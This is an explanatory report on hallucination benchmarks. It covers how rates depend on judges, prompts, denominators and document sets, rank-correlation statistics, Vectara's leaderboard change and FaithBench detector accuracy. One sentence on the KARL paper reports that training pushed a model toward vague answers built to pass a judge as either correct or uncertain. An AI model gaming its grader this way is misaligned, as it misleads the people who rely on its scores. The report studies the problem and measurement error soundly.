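# How stable hallucination benchmark rankings are when the judge, the prompt or the task changes

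## How a hallucination rate is produced, and what it means for a ranking to be stable

A hallucination is a statement that an AI model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source the model had to use. Hallucination benchmarks measure how often this happens. A benchmark's maker gives the same questions or documents to many language models (the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), checks their responses, and publishes a hallucination rate for each model. Most makers then rank the models by rate on a leaderboard, which developers and companies consult when choosing a model.

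Every hallucination rate depends on choices about which questions to ask, how to word the prompt, how to check the answers and how to calculate the rate, and another benchmark maker could reasonably choose differently. Changing one of these choices may shift the rates, reorder the models, or both. A buyer who wants the best model available cares mainly about the order, while a hospital planning for the errors its staff must catch cares about the rate itself. An unchanged order doesn't help the hospital if the true rate is five times the published one.

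### Unfaithful answers and untrue ones

Researchers use "hallucination" for two kinds of error. In a faithfulness error, an answer or summary disagrees with a document the model received. In a factuality error, it disagrees with the facts of the world, whether or not the model received a document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. In the faithfulness example, a model summarizes an article about an imaginary company, TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model writes that TechCorp beat expectations, an error a reader can catch from the article alone. In the factuality example, a model answering from memory names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

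The same sentence can pass one standard and fail the other. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a passage states that water has a smell and the summary calls water odorless, the summary is true but unfaithful. A benchmark for summaries would count this as a hallucination, but a benchmark for general knowledge would not. A benchmark's maker therefore first has to decide what counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

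Claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts need a rule too. Suppose the TechCorp summary adds a figure for the company's workforce that appears nowhere in the article. Liu and colleagues would label the claim "unknown" if nobody could evaluate it, and would not automatically call it a hallucination. Bao and colleagues count unsupported additions as hallucinations, but use a separate label, "benign", for those that general knowledge supports. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, only for output that departs from the model's input or its training data, so a false claim that matches the training data would not count.

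### One question, from prompt to rank

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory with no document or web search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *AA-Omniscience*. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke (the heat it gives off when it burns), in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8.

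An automated agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative publications, rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones, and filtered the rest for difficulty by testing them on models from many laboratories. A benchmark that keeps only hard questions will produce higher hallucination rates than one that keeps easy ones. In a summarization benchmark, the choice of documents affects the rate in the same way. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software and runs a well-known summarization leaderboard, now uses more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, split roughly evenly between simple and complex text.

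The benchmark's maker next chooses the prompt, the instruction that accompanies the question. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to give just the answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. Without that last sentence, models would presumably guess more. Vectara tells the model to use no outside knowledge, to keep the summary within 20 percent of the original's length, and to return a fixed sentence if it cannot summarize the text. The length limit can lower the hallucination rate, because a shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

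The model then answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the benchmark's maker must decide whether to take one answer or several, and how much randomness to allow. Jackson and colleagues take one answer per question. They list four possible answers to the coke question and the verdict on each, and their formula for the hallucination rate determines how each verdict counts.

| Answer to the coal coke question | Verdict | Counts as a hallucination? | In the denominator? |
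|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | No | No |
| "25" | Partially correct | No | Yes |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted | No | Yes |

The number of possible verdicts is also a choice. If the only options were "right" and "wrong", the grader would have to put the answer "25" in one or the other. The strictness of the grading matters too. The grading instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. They accept 100.2 million for a reference of 100 million, yet give only partial credit to 28.1 million for a reference of 28. Even a grader who follows these rules exactly will have to use their own judgment in some cases.

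The judge, also called the grader, is the person or system that issues the verdict. Human labelling is the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues note in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). For example, judging the answers of the 36 models in the AA-Omniscience paper to 6,000 questions takes 216,000 verdicts, and every new model adds 6,000 more. People also disagree. For FaithBench, 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled a few hundred deliberately difficult summaries. When they worked independently, agreement on some batches was as low as zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose a good deal after they discussed their differences.

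Most makers therefore use a model as judge, and there are two kinds. One is a specialised detection model, which does only this job. Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), for example, takes a document and a summary and returns a number between 0 and 1. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. That cut-off is a choice, and moving it to 0.6 could only raise the rates. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, HHEM is based on a small Microsoft text model with further training for the task. An open version has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, so it takes little computing power to run.

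The alternative is a general chat model, the same kind of system as those under test, with grading instructions in its prompt. The benchmark's maker can change the grading rules quickly by rewriting the prompt. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after finding that it matched manual grading better than three other candidates did. Either kind of judge can assess a summary as a whole or claim by claim. Both kinds make mistakes, which distort the rates if they affect some models more than others.

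An abstention is an answer in which the model declines or says it does not know, and benchmark makers need a way to recognise one. AA-Omniscience uses the same grader to identify abstentions and to mark other answers. The grader's instructions include an example in which the model says it does not know who devised a philosophical thought experiment, then offers two names, one of them right. The correct grade for that answer is "not attempted". Vectara's original leaderboard treated responses of five words or fewer as refusals. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to know their limits, searches for set phrases such as "I don't know" and passes only the remaining answers to a judge. It does this because, when the judge alone sorted answers into correct, incorrect and abstained, training pushed the model towards vague replies that could pass as correct if they happened to contain the answer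 and as uncertain if they did not.

Finally, the maker divides. The denominator is the set of answers of which the hallucinations are a share, and benchmarks use at least three. The simplest is all questions. Vectara divides by the articles the model actually summarized, leaving refusals out and reporting them separately as an "answer rate". Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions the model failed to get fully right:

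$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the partially correct ones and *a* the abstentions. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

Two models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks about people, places and other entities, show how much this matters. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both passed its first check, whether a response matches the entity's description, on 38.80% of questions. But Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. The paper reports rates over all questions, and the other two rows are calculated from its figures.

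| Hallucinations as a share of | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| questions the model answered | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| questions the model did not get right | 49.0% | 95.9% |

Llama comes out ahead every time, though its lead ranges from 17 to 47 points. The order can also flip, even when every answer and verdict stays the same. For example, on 1,000 questions, model X might get 600 right and 300 wrong and abstain on 100, while model Y gets 200 right and 400 wrong and abstains on 400. X then hallucinates less than Y as a share of all questions (30% against 40%), but more as a share of the questions each model failed to get right (75% against 50%).

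A ranking depends partly on which models are eligible. A model could keep its hallucination rate down by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara's chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

### When the numbers move and when the order moves

The level is the reported rate and the rank is a model's place in the order. Five invented models, scored by a lenient judge and then by a strict one, illustrate the difference:

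| Model | Lenient judge | Rank | Strict judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| B | 4% | 2 | 11% | 3 |
| C | 5% | 3 | 10% | 2 |
| D | 9% | 4 | 24% | 5 |
| E | 12% | 5 | 19% | 4 |

The levels are not stable, since the average rate rises from 6.4% to 14.2%. The order is more stable. Five models make ten pairs, and eight of those are in the same order under both judges. The other two, B with C and D with E, are inversions, meaning that their order is swapped.

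Kendall's tau is a count of pairs turned into a score. In its original form, which NIST's *KENDALLS TAU*, a reference page from the US standards agency, calls tau-a, it is

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $N_d$ the number of inversions, and $n$ the number of models. Here that gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical orders score 1 and reversed orders −1.

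Spearman's rho works from how far each model has moved. If $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, and no models tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A has not moved and the other four have moved one place each, so the squares add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two measures respond differently to a fall of more than one place. If A had dropped to third, with B and C each moving up one place and D and E staying put, there would again be two inversions and a tau of 0.6, but the squares would add up to 6 and rho would be 0.7.

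Leaderboards often round to one decimal place, which produces ties. A variant called tau-b, which *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses to compare rankings, allows for them by changing what the count is divided by:

$$\tau_b = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\sqrt{U_1 U_2}}$$

Here $U_1$ is the number of pairs not tied in the first ranking, and $U_2$ is the same count for the second. If there are no ties, both equal the total number of pairs, and tau-b equals tau-a.

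Rankings can change considerably even when the coefficient seems high. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which added harder tests to a programming benchmark, found a rho of 0.79 between the old and new rankings of 30 AI agents and called that substantial instability. An earlier, gentler set of added tests had given 0.98. By the formula for rho, ignoring ties, 0.79 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of between five and six places, and 0.98 to less than two. On short lists, a high coefficient can also arise by chance. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 14 have two inversions or fewer when compared with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would reach a tau of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

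Both coefficients also ignore things a buyer may care about. Swapping first and second place lowers them as much as swapping fourth and fifth. An inversion also counts the same whether the two models are ten points apart or a tenth of a point apart. This is a weakness, because very small gaps may not reflect a real difference between the models.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions its maker could have asked. A different draw would have given slightly different rates even with the same models, prompt and judge. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate how different. For a rate *r* measured on *n* independent items, the standard error is

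$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

and the true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time.

If two models each summarize 1,000 documents and hallucinate in 14 and 20 of the summaries, their hallucination rates are 1.4% and 2.0%, with standard errors of 0.37 and 0.44 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.58 points. The gap is therefore 0.6 points, plus or minus 1.1 at 95% confidence, so the second model may well be the better one. A leaderboard would still rank the first model higher, quite possibly by several places.

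Adding items reduces sampling error slowly. At 7,700 items, a rate of 10% still has a standard error of about 0.34 points, and two models near that rate must differ by almost a full point before their order is secure. Miller's sample-size formula gives roughly 7,300 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 1.4% and 2.0%, if the two models' errors are unrelated.

The two models' failures are usually related, because models tend to fail on the same hard items. When both have faced the same set, an analyst can make use of this by comparing them item by item, which is called a paired comparison. Suppose that, in the example of 14 and 20 bad summaries, both models failed on the same ten documents. Those ten don't help determine which model is better, so the comparison rests on the four failures unique to one model and the ten unique to the other. The standard error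 of the difference falls from 0.58 to 0.37 points, which is still too large to settle the order. If all 14 of the first model's failures were also among the second's 20, the standard error would be 0.24 points and the 0.6-point gap would be convincing. With no overlap, pairing would not reduce the standard error.

Two leaderboards with identical rates can therefore support different conclusions, and readers need the item-by-item results to tell which conclusion each one supports. For the same reason, a single error bar for each model is generally not enough to compare every pair of models, a point that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes about leaderboards in general.

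Error bars can also be too narrow, because the formula assumes independent items and benchmarks often ask several questions about one text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Few benchmark makers address this problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for computing error bars, says the field has largely published its results without them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

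If a benchmark's maker draws new questions and two models with similar rates swap places, chance may be the whole explanation. If the maker keeps the same answers and replaces only the judge, the swap comes from the judging. Even then, if the first judge gave the models rates of 1.4% and 2.0% on 1,000 items, its results had not established which model hallucinates less. The standard error measures only the variation from sampling questions. A judge that misreads one model's style in the same way on every item will shift that model's rate without noticeably widening its error bar.

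## Vectara's summarization leaderboard before and after its documents changed

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on Vectara's leaderboard, one of the lowest. In November, Vectara launched a new version of the leaderboard with harder documents, and GPT-5's rate on it was above 10%. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from about 44th place in August to first. Vectara had changed more than the documents, though. In one comparison of nine models, GPT-5 also accounts for most of the change in ranking order.

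### How the board scores a summary

HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, scores each summary from 0 (the article supports none of it) to 1 (the article supports all of it). Every summary that scores below 0.5 counts equally as a hallucination, regardless of how low it scores or how many details it invents.

The hallucination rate excludes refusals, but the chart of the top 25 requires an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits how much a model can gain by refusing. For example, a model that refuses 5% of the articles and hallucinates in 5% of the rest would have had a rate of at most 9.75% if it had answered them all.

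Vectara tests summaries because the judge can check them against the original article. The task also resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and a model answers from the results. Vectara's intended customers are the many companies that use chatbots this way.

### What Vectara changed

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the old board's documentation in its listing *hallucination-leaderboard*. The copy includes the full table from August 12, 2025, with about 160 entries. Comparing it with Vectara's launch post for the new board shows how much changed.

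| | August 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 short texts, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail | 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sports to law |
| Prompt | Summarize concisely, cover the core information, use only the passage | Use only the passage, do not infer, stay within 20% of its length, keep its tone |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1, according to the documentation | HHEM-2.3 |
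| Denominator | The 831 documents that every model summarized, according to the documentation | The articles that the model in question summarized |

Tokens are word fragments, and 32,000 of them come to about 24,000 English words. Vectara classes 3,792 of the new articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a first-person news article about panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is from the reference manual for an electronic device. In the manual, one group of pins sets the width of a data bus, another sets the order in which the device tries its start-up modes, and a third is reserved. A summary could mix up two of these groups and still read well.

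Vectara changed the documents because models had bunched together at the top of the old leaderboard, where nearly 100 of the about 160 entries had hallucination rates below 5%. With 831 documents, each hallucinated summary added 0.12 percentage points to a model's rate, so two models ten places apart could differ by only a handful of summaries.

Vectara describes the new prompt as slightly different from the old one. It no longer asks for the core information in the passage, it is stricter about inference, and it gives the model a fixed sentence to use if it can't summarize the text. The last two changes would tend to lower hallucination rates by discouraging guesses and making it easier to decline. The rewording therefore seems unlikely to explain why rates went up, although no published run tests the two prompts on the same articles.

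A change of detector is harder to rule out. Vectara states in *Hallucination Detection*, a post comparing two versions of HHEM, that HHEM-2.3 powers the leaderboard, but its August documentation names HHEM-2.1. The post comes before the November launch in the order of Vectara's blog, so Vectara had already switched detectors while the old documents were in use. If it switched before the August table, the documentation was out of date. If it switched afterwards, the old and new rates come from different detectors as well as different documents.

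A new version of HHEM could change the rates substantially. On one set of news summaries, Vectara found that HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of hallucinated summaries, while the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, caught at most 38%. The August board used the commercial HHEM-2.1, which may have been better than the free version, so the gap between the two boards' detectors is unknown.

The denominator also changed, at least according to the documentation. The old documentation describes scoring every model on the same 831 documents, which prevents a model from gaining by skipping the hard ones. But Vectara may not have been doing this by August. *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, a TechRadar news story about the old leaderboard, gives OpenAI's o3-mini a rate of 0.795%. That rate matches 8 summaries out of 1,006, but no whole number out of 831 (six would be 0.72% and seven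 0.84%). In any case, refusals can't account for much of GPT-5's old score, because the model summarized more than 99% of the documents.

### Old rates and new ones

The table compares the old and new rates for seven models. The August figures come from the old leaderboard. The last column comes from a secondary compilation of Vectara's results. That compilation's August figures for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 match the old leaderboard's. A dash means no figure.

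| Model | August 2025 | Vectara's launch post | Secondary compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | – |
| Mistral Large | 4.1% (Mistral Large 2) | "not far behind" 3.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | – | 5.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 version) | over 10% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal effort) | over 10% | 15.1% |

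The lowest hallucination rate was 0.6% on the old board and 3.3% on the new one at launch. A rate of 3.3% would have ranked about 55th on the old board in August. Vectara expected higher rates because it had chosen longer and more difficult articles.

However, the rates rose by different proportions, so a buyer cannot use a single factor to convert an old rate into a new one. GPT-5's rate rose almost elevenfold and GPT-4.1's nearly threefold, while Flash-Lite's rose by 0.4 points, which is within sampling error for the old board.

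DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate seems to have fallen from 14.3% to 11.3%, but the two figures may be for different versions of the model. The August board listed both the original, at 14.3%, and a May 2025 revision, at 7.7%. If the new board tested the revision, R1's rate rose, as did most other models' rates.

GPT-5 has a similar problem. OpenAI lets users choose how much the model reasons before it answers, and the August board listed two of these settings. GPT-5 ranked 13th at high effort, with a rate of 1.4%, and about 80 places lower at minimal effort, with 4.9%. The launch post lists the model only as "GPT-5", without the setting. If Vectara used high effort both times, the rate rose about elevenfold. If it used minimal effort the second time, the matching old rate is 4.9% and the rise is about threefold.

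In August, TechRadar reported that GPT-5 hallucinated less than GPT-4o, at 1.4% against 1.49%, a difference of one summary in about 1,000 documents. If Vectara had listed only the minimal setting, GPT-5's rate would have been more than three times GPT-4o's, and the headline would have been the opposite.

The order of the models also changed. In August, GPT-5 at high effort and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, were both ahead of Flash-Lite, but in November both were well behind it. gpt-oss-120b's August lead over Flash-Lite did not clearly show that it was the better model, because half a point on 831 documents is within sampling error. GPT-5's lead of 1.5 points was about twice its standard error, so its fall behind Flash-Lite probably reflects a real change in how the two models compare under the old and new conditions.

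Flash-Lite's climb from 44th place to first overstates its progress, though. Vectara did not re-test models that it believed had fallen out of wide use, and many of the entries above Flash-Lite in August were older models or previews. Flash-Lite may have gained some places only because those models left the list.

### How much of the reshuffling is GPT-5

The secondary compilation covers nine models that appear on both boards. Spearman's rho between their old and new rankings is about 0.25 with GPT-5 included and about 0.79 without it, which suggests that the old ranking was a poor guide to the new one mainly because of GPT-5.

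The two figures are consistent with each other, and working through them shows how one model can have so large an effect. For eight models, a rho of 0.79 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 18:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} = 0.79$$

GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the nine on the old board and the highest on the new one. Putting it back at the top of the old list pushes each of the other eight down a place there, but not in the new list, and their squares then add up to 26. GPT-5 itself has moved eight places, which adds 64. The total is 90, so

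$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 90}{9 \times 80} = 0.25$$

If the other eight models had kept the same order, GPT-5's fall alone would still have lowered rho to 0.4. Kendall's tau would have fallen only to 0.56, because it counts the eight pairs whose order reversed, while rho squares the number of places each model moved.

A low rho on a short list can therefore mean that the whole order is unreliable, or that most of it held and one model fell sharply. Here the low rho is mostly due to GPT-5. Leaving it out gives a better picture of the other eight models, but doesn't correct the original coefficient, since removing the model that fits worst can raise any coefficient. With only eight models, a rough 95% interval around their rho of 0.79 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so their order before and after the change could be anything from loosely similar to nearly identical.

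GPT-5's first place among the nine was also uncertain. Its 1.4% rate had a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly have been between about 0.6% and 2.2%. More than 25 other entries on the August board had rates in that range, including GPT-4.1 at 2.0%. GPT-5's last place, measured on 7,700 articles, is much more certain. Its 15.1% rate is 9.5 points above GPT-4.1's 5.6%, plus or minus about one point.

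Rho also depends on the setting chosen for GPT-5. If the compilation had used the minimal-effort score of 4.9%, GPT-5 would have started behind GPT-4.1 instead of at the top, and rho would have been higher with no change to any summary or verdict.

GPT-5's sharp fall may be the most important result on the leaderboard for a buyer. A company that chose GPT-5 from those nine models because of its score on short news stories, then used it on long technical manuals, could have ended up with the worst of them. The company could not have foreseen this from the old leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored about as well as its neighbours. But the fall doesn't show whether the articles, the detector or the reasoning setting caused it, and it is no reason to expect the next model to fall as far.

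### Why the reasoning models did badly

Vectara listed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 as "thinking" models with hallucination rates above 10%, and Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.6%. These are reasoning models, which can work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. They tend to beat other models at mathematics and programming, so their poor results on summaries surprised people.

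One explanation is that reasoning models infer too much. A model that has worked through an article may connect two facts and state a conclusion the article never draws. The conclusion may be true, but HHEM checks only whether the article supports it. Such a summary would also violate the new prompt, which forbids inference.

This is plausible, and on the old documents one pair of models fits it. DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries, against 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model. The difference was large enough for Vectara to write about it on its blog well before the new board existed. But R1 and V3 differ in more than whether they reason. A fairer test compares one model at several settings, and the August table in Ecosyste.ms allows a few such comparisons:

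| Model and setting | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 96 words |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | 84 words |
| o4-mini, high effort | 5.1% | 79 words |
| o4-mini, no setting given | 4.6% | 82 words |
| o4-mini, low effort | 6.8% | 82 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.5% | 100 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 4.4% | 98 words |

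More reasoning did no measurable harm in any of these comparisons. It seems to have helped GPT-5 a good deal, since the 3.5-point gap is about four times its standard error. The differences for o4-mini and Claude are small enough to be due to chance. So if reasoning causes hallucinations in summaries, it doesn't do so on every kind of text. It may do so mainly on long or technical articles, which the old leaderboard didn't have and which leave more for a model to work out. Running GPT-5 at high and minimal effort on the new articles, with the same detector, would test this.

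Another explanation is that reasoning models write longer summaries. Because HHEM gives one verdict per summary, every extra claim is another chance to fail. If every claim has the same 1% chance of being unsupported and the errors are independent, a summary with five claims fails 4.9% of the time and one with 15 claims fails 14% of the time. The new prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, but this does little to prevent the problem on the longest articles, where it allows nearly 5,000 words.

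The arithmetic is sound, but the August data give the idea little support. GPT-5's high-effort summaries were longer than its minimal-effort ones and had fewer hallucinations. The original DeepSeek-R1 wrote shorter summaries than V3 and had a far higher hallucination rate. When DeepSeek revised R1 in May 2025, its average summary grew from 77 words to 139 and its hallucination rate fell by nearly half. Across the August board, the ten entries with the lowest rates and the ten with the highest both averaged 71 words. Length could still matter on the new articles, because many of the worst entries were small or old models that may have failed for other reasons, and summaries of about 100 words are weak evidence about summaries of 1,000.

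The articles themselves seem to affect hallucination rates. Vectara found higher rates for high-complexity articles than for low-complexity ones in every model it compared. When it sorted the articles into ten groups by length, rates generally rose with length. The prompt and the detector stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain these differences.

The detector may still exaggerate the effect of length, because it doesn't work equally well on short and long texts. In a test on summaries of council meetings, Vectara found that HHEM-2.3 caught 59% of the hallucinated summaries when the source text was short and 73% when it was long. A model that hallucinated equally often on both would therefore appear to hallucinate about a quarter more often on the long texts, even if the detector raised no false alarms. The dividing line between short and long was about 4,600 characters, or a page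 and a half, so the test doesn't show how HHEM performs on an article of 24,000 words.

None of this explains why reasoning models in particular fell so far. HHEM-2.3 might give their writing style lower scores, or they might handle technical material worse than their reputation suggests. To separate the causes, Vectara would have to change one thing at a time, for example by rescoring the August summaries with HHEM-2.3 or giving the old documents to the same models with the new prompt, but the launch post reports neither test.

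### The board in 2026

Vectara still runs the new version. A summary of the project by the software agency DEV.co, *hallucination-leaderboard*, records an update on May 11, 2026. It describes a leaderboard of more than 100 models, with HHEM-2.3 as the judge and more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words.

Vectara keeps those articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them. It published the models' summaries for the old board, so anyone could score them again with a different judge, but outsiders can't do that with the new articles. They can run the free HHEM-2.1-Open on their own documents, though DEV.co warns that the results may differ from the published rankings.

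Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM-2.3 and a product that corrects hallucinations, and its launch post ends by offering both to readers. High hallucination rates on the leaderboard help advertise these products. In August the leaderboard also included Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which ranked fifth with a rate of 0.9% according to Vectara's detector. Neither fact shows that the scores are biased, but outsiders can do little to check them because the articles are private and the detector is proprietary.

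## The same summaries under different judges

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, selected 750 summaries from the company's old leaderboard. Ten models had summarized the same 75 passages. The researchers had people label every summary, which allowed a direct test of judges. Tamber and colleagues then used those labels to build a more accurate judge.

### Human labels for 750 difficult summaries

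To find summaries that are hard for automatic judges to grade, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors over the leaderboard's summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, two Google models called True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo with grading instructions. They first selected passages where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They later dropped passages with stray captions or advertisements, and some about European sports because the annotators didn't know the terminology.

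Two or three annotators read each summary and labelled the suspect phrases. A phrase is "unwanted" if the passage contradicts it, or if neither the passage nor general knowledge supports it. It is "benign" if only general knowledge or logic supports it. It is "questionable" if reasonable people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Each summary gets the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it. Unwanted is the worst label, followed by questionable and then benign.

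The hallucination rate depends on how many of these labels count as hallucinations. The table gives each model's rate as a share of its 75 summaries, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
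| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.3% (7) | 74.7% (7) | 80.0% (6) |
| Command-R | 68.0% (8) | 84.0% (10) | 92.0% (10) |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% (10) | 78.7% (9) | 85.3% (9) |

The average hallucination rate rises from 57% to 77% as the definition of hallucination widens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh, because in 21% of its summaries the only fault is a benign addition. A reader who welcomes correct background information might rank it near the top, but a publisher that wants summaries to stick strictly to the article would rank it much lower.

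The ranking mostly holds between the narrowest and the widest definition. Of the 45 pairs of models, seven swap order and one is tied on the narrowest definition, for a Kendall's tau-b of 0.67. But each model has only 75 summaries, so each rate has a standard error of up to six percentage points, and GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5-Turbo on unwanted hallucinations by three summaries.

People also agree less about the borderline labels. After the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement on whether a summary was consistent or unwanted was 0.75, on the scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.68 with benign as a third category, and to 0.58 with questionable instead. So the human ranking used as the standard for automatic judges depends partly on the definition of hallucination and partly on the annotators.

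The labels also suggest that one of Vectara's published rates was too low. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries. If those passages came from a set of about 1,000, GPT-4o's rate on the whole set was at least 3%, even if all its other summaries were perfect. Vectara's leaderboard listed its rate as 1.49% in August 2025. Vectara may have collected new summaries from GPT-4o in the meantime, and a more lenient way of combining the annotators' labels would lower the count somewhat. If neither explains the gap, HHEM missed at least half of this model's hallucinations.

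### How well the detectors matched people

Bao and colleagues scored the detectors against the human labels, counting unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated, and benign ones as acceptable. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of acceptable ones it passes. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%.

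| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS, with GPT-4o | 62.3% |
| TruLens | 61.1% |
| o1-mini | 61.2% (short prompt), 58.7% (step-by-step prompt) |
| o3-mini | 58.9% (short), 58.2% (step-by-step) |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% (short), 52.2% (step-by-step) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 56.0% (short), 53.6% (step-by-step) |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
| MiniCheck, three versions | 55.2%, 52.0%, 50.1% |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% |
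| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |
| AlignScore, large and base | 52.0%, 51.3% |
| True-NLI | 51.0% |
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% |

RAGAS and TruLens break a summary into sentences or claims and check them one at a time, which seems to help. GPT-4o did 6 to 10 points better inside RAGAS than when it judged whole summaries.

These scores understate how well the detectors usually work, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which the detectors disagreed. On three other sets of human-labelled summaries, Tamber and colleagues found that HHEM-2.1-Open scored between 64% and 77%, and GPT-4o with plain instructions between 80% and 85%. But good models get nearly all the easy summaries right, so the order at the top of a leaderboard depends mostly on the summaries that judges find difficult.

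For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. The MiniCheck models were more cautious, with false alarms making up 24 to 30% of their errors. Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can therefore produce very different hallucination rates for the same summaries.

### FaithJudge and the human ranking

Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge is a method for giving a model judge the benefit of earlier human labels:

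1. People label the hallucinations in several models' summaries of one article.
2. When another model summarizes that article, the judge receives the new summary together with the old ones and their labels. The labels include the exact phrases that people objected to and the relevant parts of the article.
3. The judge decides whether the new summary contains a hallucination.

This should help because different models often make the same mistake. For example, some FaithBench passages combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, and a summary may wrongly credit one with the other's achievements. A judge given earlier summaries in which people marked this error can check for it in a new summary of the same passage.

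Tamber and colleagues tested the method by having the judge assess each FaithBench summary with the other nine summaries of the same article as examples. They compared the judge's verdicts with the human labels, using only summaries that most annotators had called either unwanted or consistent.

| Judge | Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | FaithJudge | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | FaithJudge | 79.5% |
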